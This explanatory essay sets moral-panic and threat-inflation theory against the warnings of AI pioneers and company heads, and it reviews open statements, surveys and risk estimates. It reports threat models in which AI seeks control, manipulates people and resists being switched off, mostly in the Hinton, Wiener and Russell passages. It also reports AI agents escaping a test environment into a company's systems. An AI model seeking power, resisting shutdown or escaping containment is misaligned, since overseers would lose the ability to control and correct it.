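# When AI's builders warn about AI: a problem for theories of panic, and the charge that the warnings are marketing

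## What panic and threat-inflation models say about who raises the alarm

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about a group or practice that people come to see as a threat to society, in which the alarm far exceeds what the harm warrants. Sociologists have studied moral panics since the early 1970s, and scholars in neighbouring fields have described two similar phenomena. A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology or its use. Threat inflation, a term from security studies, means stirring up concern about a danger beyond what a disinterested analysis would support. Here, "panic models" refers to accounts of all three.

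Artificial intelligence (AI) is an awkward case for theories of panic and threat inflation. Some of the people who invented its core methods, and some who run the companies that sell it, have warned publicly that it could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Some critics reply that the warnings are a kind of marketing. To show why this case is unusual, this section first describes who usually raises the alarm in these theories, whom they blame, and who benefits.

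### Crusaders and folk devils

The American sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that conduct becomes deviant only when somebody makes a rule against it and somebody applies the rule. He called the people who do this moral entrepreneurs. Some, such as temperance crusaders, campaign to persuade others that some conduct is wrong and to get a rule against it. Others, such as the police, enforce the rules, which gives them a job and a reason to keep finding offenders.

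In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), Stanley Cohen treats the crusader as one of several participants in a panic. A person, group or condition comes to look like a threat to a society's values, and the mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians then speak out in defence of those values, accredited experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities find some way of coping, until the trouble fades or changes form. Cohen calls the person or group whom everyone blames the folk devil.

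Cohen's own case was the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two British youth subcultures that skirmished at seaside resorts in the early 1960s. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008), a survey of the field, sorts Cohen's actors into four sets. The first was the press, which exaggerated who had done what, predicted worse if nobody acted, and made the words "Mod" and "Rocker" into signs of menace. Cohen attributed this to the normal habits of newsmaking, not to conspiracy. The second set, the moral entrepreneurs, were residents' groups and local campaigners. The third was the police, courts and politicians, whom Cohen called the control culture. They began to see deviance everywhere and ask for harsher powers, and legislators strengthened a drugs law already on its way and brought in another law on criminal damage. The fourth set was the public, in whose name the others acted. Cohen interviewed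 members of the public and found that they could accept the media's picture and doubt it at the same time.

The Mods and Rockers were the folk devils, and the press benefited most clearly. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) calls the mass media the typical prime movers and prime beneficiaries of these episodes, because a sensation sells papers and then supplies more news as people take sides. Adults who felt rejected by the affluent young also gained, though less definitely, from hearing their own values reaffirmed. The model gives folk devils no role in warning the public about themselves.

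In an introduction he added in 2002, Cohen insisted that calling something a moral panic means that people have exaggerated it, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, not that it is imaginary. He also thought that a panic needs a suitable enemy, a soft target with little power to answer back. His example of a panic that failed to take hold was the case of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom a gang of white youths stabbed to death in London in 1993. An official inquiry later found institutional racism in the police, and most of the ingredients of a panic seemed to be in place. Cohen thought that none took hold partly because the police were unsuitable folk devils, since they could deny or play down the charge.

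### Where a panic starts

Cohen gave the press the leading role in the early stages of a panic, but others soon argued that panics start elsewhere. Critcher describes how, in 1978, Stuart Hall and colleagues traced the British alarm over "mugging" to officials. Journalists depend on police and judges for crime news, so those officials define the problem and the press repeats their definition.

In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda named five marks of a moral panic: heightened concern, hostility towards the supposed wrongdoers, fairly wide consensus, alarm out of proportion to the harm, and volatility, since panics flare up and subside. They then compared three models of where the alarm comes from.

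In the grassroots model, panic rises from anxieties that ordinary people already have. *Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009) describes a rumour that fits this model. In the late 1960s, people in the French city of Orléans said that employees of six dress shops were drugging young women and shipping them abroad into prostitution. The supposed kidnappers were Jewish. The rumour spread even though no mainstream institution confirmed it and the police took no action.

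In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group stirs up fear about an issue it knows is exaggerated, to distract from problems it cannot or will not solve. Something like this may have happened in Boise, Idaho, in 1955 and 1956, when the local newspaper and the county prosecutor led a hunt for homosexual men. The journalist John Gerassi claimed a decade later that a circle of rich conservatives had started the investigation to discredit a reformist city government. That is one reporter's interpretation, and it shows why the model is hard to support, since doing so requires evidence of what people privately knew and wanted.

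In the interest-group model, panics start in the middle ranks of society, among professional associations, churches, activists and police forces. During the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, for example, activists claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year. Congress responded with two laws, one of which set up a national centre for missing and exploited children. Attention declined from 1985 as journalists attacked the numbers, but the organisations still made lasting gains. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that elites were marginal to most panics, and that the most effective panics combined popular feeling with middle-class agitation.

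### When the feared thing is a technology

In all these cases the folk devil is a kind of person. In *To Catch a Predator?* (2008), Alice Marwick coined "technopanics" for moral panics over contemporary technology and studied two of them, the 1996 scare over online pornography and the later one over sexual predators on the social network MySpace. In both, she argued, media coverage of a danger to children led directly to legislation on internet content. In the first case, according to *Technopanics and the Great Social Networking Scare* (2008), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, *Time* magazine relied on a study that classed 83.5 percent of online images as pornographic. Scholars debunked the figure at once, but Congress had already rushed to judgement, and it passed a ban on "indecent" online content that the courts struck down. Adam Thierer, another early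 user of the term, supplied a longer history in 2009. The online-safety writer Anne Collier quoted its example of children who heard that rock and roll would make them tools of the devil, and who grew up fine.

The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, asks why such episodes keep coming back. She defines a technology panic as a time when intense worry about a certain technology grips the general population, and she divides the cycle into four stages:

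1. Panic creation. A new technology spreads, especially among children, and people link it to some social change that already troubles them.
2. Political outsourcing. Politicians take up the worry, gain from doing so, and hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. Wheel reinvention. With no shared theory to build on, researchers start again from the questions their predecessors asked about the last technology.
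4. No progress, and a new panic. Evidence comes too slowly to guide policy, and a newer device draws everyone's attention away.

Radio drama, which hardly anyone worries about now, once caused similar alarm. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

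Orben is unusually explicit about who gains from a panic over technology. Politicians get headlines for defending children and standing up to an industry, and may get to avoid harder subjects such as inequality. Researchers get funding and prestige. These benefits to researchers don't show that the worry is baseless, and Orben does not say they do. In her account, the companies that make the technology are the ones politicians stand up to.

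A 1954 Senate hearing on horror comics put Bill Gaines, who published them, in that role. A psychiatrist, Fredric Wertham, had blamed the comics for juvenile delinquency. Senator Estes Kefauver held up a cover that showed a severed head and asked Gaines whether he thought it was in good taste. Gaines said that he did, for a horror comic. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, the industry then adopted a code of standards, many distributors refused comics without its stamp, and *Mad* was the only one of Gaines's titles to survive.

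### Officials and the Iraq war

Scholars of threat inflation start with top government officials. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an effort by elites to create concern about a threat beyond the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers four tests, any one of which is enough to identify it: claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, a series of worst-case assertions on largely unrelated questions, a double standard in weighing intelligence, and circular logic.

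Kaufmann argues that the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 met all four. President George W. Bush and his senior officials raised the alarm. They had wanted a change of regime in Baghdad since early 2001 and began a public campaign for it in the summer of 2002. They blamed Saddam Hussein and reasoned in a circle, treating his hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. They also shifted the debate from whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression in the region, which most experts thought it could, to whether anything could deter Saddam from attacking Americans at home.

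The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that stood to gain from Saddam's fall, helped the officials by supplying defectors whose stories were behind the claims about aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme and laboratories in trucks. The American government was paying for the information. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration, also helped by writing a book that won over moderates and liberals who would not have taken the White House's word. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent the following March. Much of the evidence that officials pressured intelligence analysts comes from unnamed sources. The best evidence is the written record, which shows that in October 2002 the administration published part of an intelligence estimate and withheld forty caveats and dissents.

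Not everyone thinks such alarms start at the top. The Cato Institute's *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy* argues that after 2001 officials were mostly responding to public fear of terrorism and could do little to reduce it. The same institute's *Alarums and Excursions* is closer to Kaufmann, and traces exaggerated threats to interests that benefit from an expansive foreign policy. An arms manufacturer is an obvious example, but it sells a remedy for the threat from somebody else's weapons, whereas AI's builders are warning about their own products.

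### The missing part

| Model | Usual alarm-raiser | Usual target | Usual beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral crusade | Campaigners, then enforcers | People whose conduct offends them | Campaigners who win a rule, enforcers who apply it |
| Moral panic (Mods and Rockers) | Press, then campaigners, police and politicians | Folk devils with little power | Press, defenders of existing values |
| Grassroots panic | Ordinary people | A group they already distrust | Often nobody in particular |
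| Elite-engineered panic | A powerful group | A convenient scapegoat | The same group |
| Interest-group panic | Professions, churches, activists, police | The conduct they campaign against | The same organisations |
| Technology panic | Parents, press, politicians, some researchers | A new technology and its makers | Politicians, researchers |
| Threat inflation | Officials and friendly experts | A foreign enemy | Officials and others who want the policy |

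The maker of the feared thing appears once in this table, as a target. The puzzle is that with AI, the maker is also among those raising the alarm. It is limited to makers, since the many journalists, campaigners and officials who have warned about AI fit the table well enough. It also doesn't depend on whether the warnings are true, because a maker who raises an alarm is hard to find in these models whether or not the alarm is justified.

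The closest this literature comes to a precedent is a story Garland takes from Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton. Producers of Acid House records did all they could to provoke a moral panic about the drug Ecstasy at raves, because outrage was free publicity. So theorists of panic do know of sellers who profit from alarm about what they sell. But these producers needed other people to be shocked, and did not have to warn the public in earnest that their own records might endanger humanity.

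In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called this kind of misfit an "anomaly", meaning an observation that a theory does not lead one to expect. An anomaly need not refute the theory. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, they kept the laws, looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another unseen planet but found none, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Nobody could have known beforehand which anomaly would require a new theory.

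Kuhn was writing about physics and chemistry, where theories make much sharper predictions than panic models do. Orben borrows another of Kuhn's terms, "preparadigmatic", for research on new technologies, because the researchers share no basic theory. Critcher defends moral panic analysis as an ideal type, a way of beginning an inquiry, and complains that critics make too much of single cases that don't match in every detail. That defence is fair when the mismatch is minor, but the AI case differs in who raises the alarm, which is what these models describe most fully. It is therefore worth asking whether the models can be repaired to cover the AI case.

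## The pioneers' warnings and the 2023 extinction-risk statement

AI's builders are the people who invented its core methods, run the companies that make it or work on its models. Pioneers of the field were warning about thinking machines long before there were chatbots to sell. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, said that if machines could think, they might think better than people, and "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought this danger was remote, but much closer than that of being overtaken by pigs or rats. In another talk that year, he said he expected machines to outstrip human powers and eventually take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing liked to joke, and scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant this. Some read it as comic exaggeration, others as satire aimed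 at intellectuals who feared for their own standing.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), feared more specifically that people might notice a machine's mistakes too late to switch it off. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to draughts programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. Such machines work faster than their operators can follow, and they will pursue whatever goal people give them, however badly people describe it. A factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the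 rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. People had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". AI researchers now call this the alignment problem.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added an argument about speed. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that beat every human at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a passage from his paper that Gizmodo quotes, he called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make. He added a condition that quotations often leave out, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.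 Good was hopeful then, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. By 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

Nobody invented the idea of an AI takeover in 2023 to promote a product, though a company can still use an old idea for that purpose.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Google bought his company for $44 million, according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), and he worked there part-time for a decade. At the start of May 2023, he announced that he had left. CNN reported that he said he wanted to speak freely about the risks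 of AI and had no wish to criticise Google.

Hinton has since called the widespread belief that he resigned in protest "a myth". Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, quotes him as saying that he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, though he also thought he could talk about the risks more freely afterwards. Google had asked him to stay and work on safety, but he believed he would have censored himself, because anyone who takes a company's money is influenced to some extent by its interests.

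His other reasons for going make his departure weaker evidence of conviction than the popular story suggests. But leaving did free him from an employer's interests, and he had no chatbot to promote when he gave his warnings. He kept ties to AI. He remained an emeritus professor at Toronto, and Fortune (2024) reported a year later that he was backing CuspAI, a start-up that uses AI to search for carbon-capture materials. In October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

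Hinton had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than a brain, but comparing the two changed his mind. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a conference that week that GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that March, had far fewer connections than a brain but seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one person. Digital models can also share what they learn, while a person who wants to pass on quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared the copies of a model to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learned it.

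Hinton argues that people who give an AI system a goal will also let it set its own subgoals, because that makes it more useful. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to seek control even if nobody asked it to. It wouldn't need a body to do this, because a system that has read everything Machiavelli wrote may be able to persuade people to act for it. Hinton was still making this argument in September 2026, the month he briefed US senators at the Capitol. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that, even without a bad actor, an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people.

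He offered no remedy in 2023. He thought stopping might be rational, but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries were competing. His one hopeful remark was that a takeover would be bad for every country, which gives them all a reason to cooperate.

### Bengio changes his mind

Yoshua Bengio, who teaches at the University of Montreal, came to a similar view more slowly. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that superhuman AI could escape human control. Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument but went on "looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to be frightening.

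When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then showed progress on deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to add to neural networks by new methods. That progress had probably come mostly from more computing power and data. He revised his timetable, and by August 2023 he put human-level AI five to twenty years away, with 90 percent confidence. Like Hinton, he thought superhuman AI would follow almost automatically, because computers exchange information much faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits a second. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

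Bengio also wrote that it was painful to accept that his life's work might be destructive, and that this pain draws researchers to reassuring arguments. That is a fair point about the motives of people who build AI, but it can't show who is right. He admitted that biases probably affected his own thinking too.

Since then much of his work has been on safety and policy. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. In October 2024 the European Commission appointed him to chair one of the groups that drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in a review critical of extinction claims. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* names him as the founder of LawZero, a non-profit launched in 2025 to develop AI that makes predictions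 and has no goals of its own.

### LeCun disagrees

Yann LeCun, the third winner, thinks his colleagues are wrong. He led AI research at Meta for about a decade and left at the end of 2025 to found his own company, so he is as much a builder as they are.

One of his reasons is that superhuman AI doesn't exist. In May 2023 he wrote that it was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, and that discussing its safety was premature until somebody had a basic design for even "dog-level" AI. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting text. He thinks this leaves them without a real understanding of the physical world or the ability to reason and plan, and that adding more text won't fix that.

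Another reason concerns motives. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people fear a takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive for power. Evolution, they wrote, gave animals a survival instinct and gave social animals, including humans, a desire for rank. Machines didn't evolve that way, so they will have no such drives unless somebody builds them in.

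Russell answered him in a public exchange on Facebook that autumn. He said that a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and that they would find and correct bad goals in weaker machines first. He has since compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which became reliable through years of engineering after the first one was built.

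LeCun accepts that a badly designed machine could be dangerous, but he expects engineers to get the design right by trial and error. Hinton and Bengio still disagree with him, because they fear that the first serious error could leave no chance to correct it.

His claim about what language models lack has held up less well. In 2026 a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's hard to see how they could have done that without some ability to plan. Hinton said in an October interview with the *Guardian* that people would have called the case pure fantasy a few years earlier, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

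### A letter and a single sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories cited "profound risks to society and humanity". Fortune (2023) counted 1,100 prominent signatories, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who launched an AI company of his own a few months later. By May more than 27,000 people had signed. Bengio signed, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. He told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise companies publicly until he had left. Few people at the leading laboratories signed, and none of the laboratories paused.

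On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that he kept it short to unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and how to prevent them, and because he thought a list of thirty proposals would dilute the message. He also called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

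The statement was easy to sign because it was short. People could agree with it whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down or supporting any particular law.

Roose reported more than 350 signatories on the first day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Scientists behind famous systems also signed, including David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. So did specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The centre confirmed each name by email or personal contact.

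Of the first fifty people listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, twenty-two worked at universities or research institutes, several of them in fields other than AI, such as law or climate science. Twenty worked at companies that make AI, including Microsoft and xAI. The other eight included a US congressman, a former UN disarmament official and Bill Gates. The centre chose whom to put at the top, so the proportions may not hold for the full list. Still, the companies supplied a large part of the prominent support, though far from all of it.

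No leader at Meta signed the statement. LeCun wrote that the most common reaction among AI researchers to such prophecies was "face palming". Other sceptics told reporters that the technology was too immature to threaten human existence, and that they worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Critics reviewed by Bareis and his co-authors also object that time and money devoted to a hypothetical loss of control would be better spent on addressing the harms AI already causes, or the power of the largest technology companies. Some critics saw the statement as publicity. It was still influential. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

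### The superintelligence statement of 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued a stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. In a comment printed by The Daily Beast, Russell said that it wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates.

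This time the heads of the leading Western companies did not sign. Futurism noted that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, were missing. Hassabis was not among the announced signatories either. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman had signed the one-sentence statement two years earlier, and Musk had signed the pause letter. The AI executives who did sign, such as Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, did not run any of those companies.

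| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Signatures | Heads of leading Western AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training systems beyond GPT-4 | Over 1,000 at first, over 27,000 by May | Musk, shortly before he launched xAI |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | Over 350 on the first day | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
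| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Over 1,000 at first, soon almost 65,000 | None |

The signatures show that the pioneers were willing to ask for more than the executives were. This fits the view that executives sign when they give up nothing by signing, since the 2025 demand would have stopped work that several of their companies had announced as their goal. But a person can believe in a risk and still oppose a ban, for instance because rivals might ignore it. Amodei was also among more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories who signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.

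### Are the signatories typical?

We need surveys to learn what most researchers think, because an open letter shows only the views of those who signed it. Hendrycks's centre first showed its one-sentence statement to a few well-known experts. The statement then circulated in the laboratories, where some employees added their names. Nobody published a count of those who saw it and declined to sign.

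In the largest survey on this question, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, gathered answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome at 5 or 10 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. Even so, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

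Only about 15 percent of the people the team contacted took part, so the result could depend heavily on the views of those who didn't. If 40 percent of respondents saw a risk of 10 percent or more, they would make up 6 percent of everyone contacted. The true share would then be 6 percent if none of the others agreed with them, and 91 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, and the team offered payment, which should have drawn in some people with no strong interest in the subject. But the direction of the remaining bias is unclear. Worried researchers might be keener to answer, or busy researchers at the leading companies might be both more worried and less likely to reply.

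The answers also depended on how the questions were worded. The team randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10 percent for the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The forecasts about timing were even less consistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. These answers look like rough impressions, which is probably all anyone could give.

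A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which Severin Field published in 2025, helps explain the disagreement. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Hinton's argument rests on this idea. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the argument may make people worry, or people who already worry may read about it.

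The signatories of 2023 were not a fringe, since a large minority of the colleagues who answered the two surveys saw a risk that most people would find alarming in any other technology. But both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and opinion may have changed a good deal since.

### The estimates in late 2026

People in the field call a personal estimate of this kind a p(doom), short for the probability of doom. In 2023 Hinton gave about a 10 percent chance of catastrophic consequences, and a year later he raised it. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent seemed "not unreasonable", though nobody knew how to make a proper estimate and it would be silly to say 1 percent. He was responding to a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

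Hinton used to expect the danger in thirty to fifty years, then in ten to twenty, and now thinks it could come in ten years or less. His probability has stayed the same, but the much shorter period makes the warning more serious. His figures aren't entirely consistent, however, since in the October interview he gave 10 to 20 percent over the next few decades.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had complained a month earlier that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research, and wasn't scientific just because it came from a scientist. Hinton largely conceded this, saying he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. If someone tells you that a car has a 10 percent chance of rolling over, he said, you don't get in. Huang is right that the figure isn't a measurement, but his objection applies equally to a confident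 estimate of zero.

Bengio told an Australian broadcaster in July 2023 that he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 percent, but he has also tried to show where such a number might come from. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the risk into four probabilities and combines them like this:

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

For a catastrophe, A and at least one of B and C must happen, and D must not. With made-up values of 80 percent for A, 10 percent each for B and C, and 50 percent for D, the risk is 7.6 percent. If B and C are 1 percent each, it falls to 0.8 percent. Two sensible people can therefore easily differ by a factor of about ten without either reasoning badly. Bengio suggests averaging the result over the values that a range of experts would give.

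More recently he has argued that the exact number doesn't matter much. He told Wiblin in an interview that even a 1 percent chance of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable to him. By that standard, Hinton's 10 percent and the survey's 5 percent warrant the same response. LeCun's estimate does not, because he has said AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out.

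## Warnings from AI company heads and their staff

Hinton and Bengio warn about AI from outside the companies that sell it. Other builders have given similar warnings while running or working for those companies. An executive, an employee and a former employee each risk something different by speaking out, so it matters who gave each warning and when.

### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman warned of human extinction before he had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than out of hatred. In a second post he asked governments to regulate its development. Under his proposal, companies would regularly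 show regulators what their systems could do and build in safeguards, and the state would fund those that complied. He thanked Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Baidu, for reading a draft.

In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He was at least half joking, but critics have quoted the remark against him ever since. Six months later he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

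Altman has changed his mind about the remedy more than about the danger. In May 2023 he asked a Senate committee for a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had far more to lose from licensing, but it also faced stronger Chinese competitors, and either could explain the change.

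In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon", and he suggested national or international oversight. In 2017 he told US state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation, and that regulators who waited for something to go wrong would be too late. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced xAI that July.

After founding xAI, Musk proposed a technical remedy. The company would build a system driven mainly by curiosity about the universe, and the system would keep people around because they are interesting. He gave no evidence that curiosity works that way, and curious humans have often harmed the animals they studied. He also continued to call for regulation. In 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed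 the bill, and the governor vetoed it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20 percent.

### Hassabis and Amodei

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, usually speaks in milder terms. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change and respond more quickly. He worried that people would use AI to make weapons, and that very capable systems might escape control. He suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments.

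By July 2026 he wanted something stronger than a scientific panel, which can only advise. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes his plan for a standards body that would test the most capable ("frontier") models across the whole industry. Such a body might give governments grounds to hold a model back. Other AI leaders endorsed the plan.

Dario Amodei has written more about the dangers of AI than any other executive. He worked on AI safety as early as 2016, became head of research at OpenAI, and left with colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

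Amodei published his longest warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. He asked readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that appears twelve times by Quartz's count. He warned that such a country might act against human wishes, that terrorists might use it to kill on a huge scale, and that a government or a company might use it to seize power. Even if none of this happened, it could put a great many people out of work and change society in unforeseen ways. He thought AI might be only a year or two from building its own successors.

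According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei proposed addressing the danger from AI itself by training models on a written "constitution" of values, monitoring them constantly and publishing the results. He wanted lawmakers to start with transparency rules requiring every frontier AI company to disclose its safety practices. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found these remedies more valuable than the warnings. According to Quartz, the essay also served as a positioning statement for Anthropic.

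In that essay Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it down substantially. In June he published his next policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he was still mainly worried about slow government. He compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. By September he had changed his mind about slowing AI down.

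### Staff who left, and staff who stayed

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in the same week in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that building machines smarter than humans was inherently dangerous, and that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and safety. He joined Anthropic, another AI company, before the end of the month, which suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was building AI rather than to anyone building it at all.

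A few weeks later, thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. The letter listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. The signatories asked companies to stop making people promise not to criticise them, to support open criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after those channels had failed, but they didn't ask for a slower pace of development.

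All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while still working at a company on the list, and he said he had no particular complaint about his employer.

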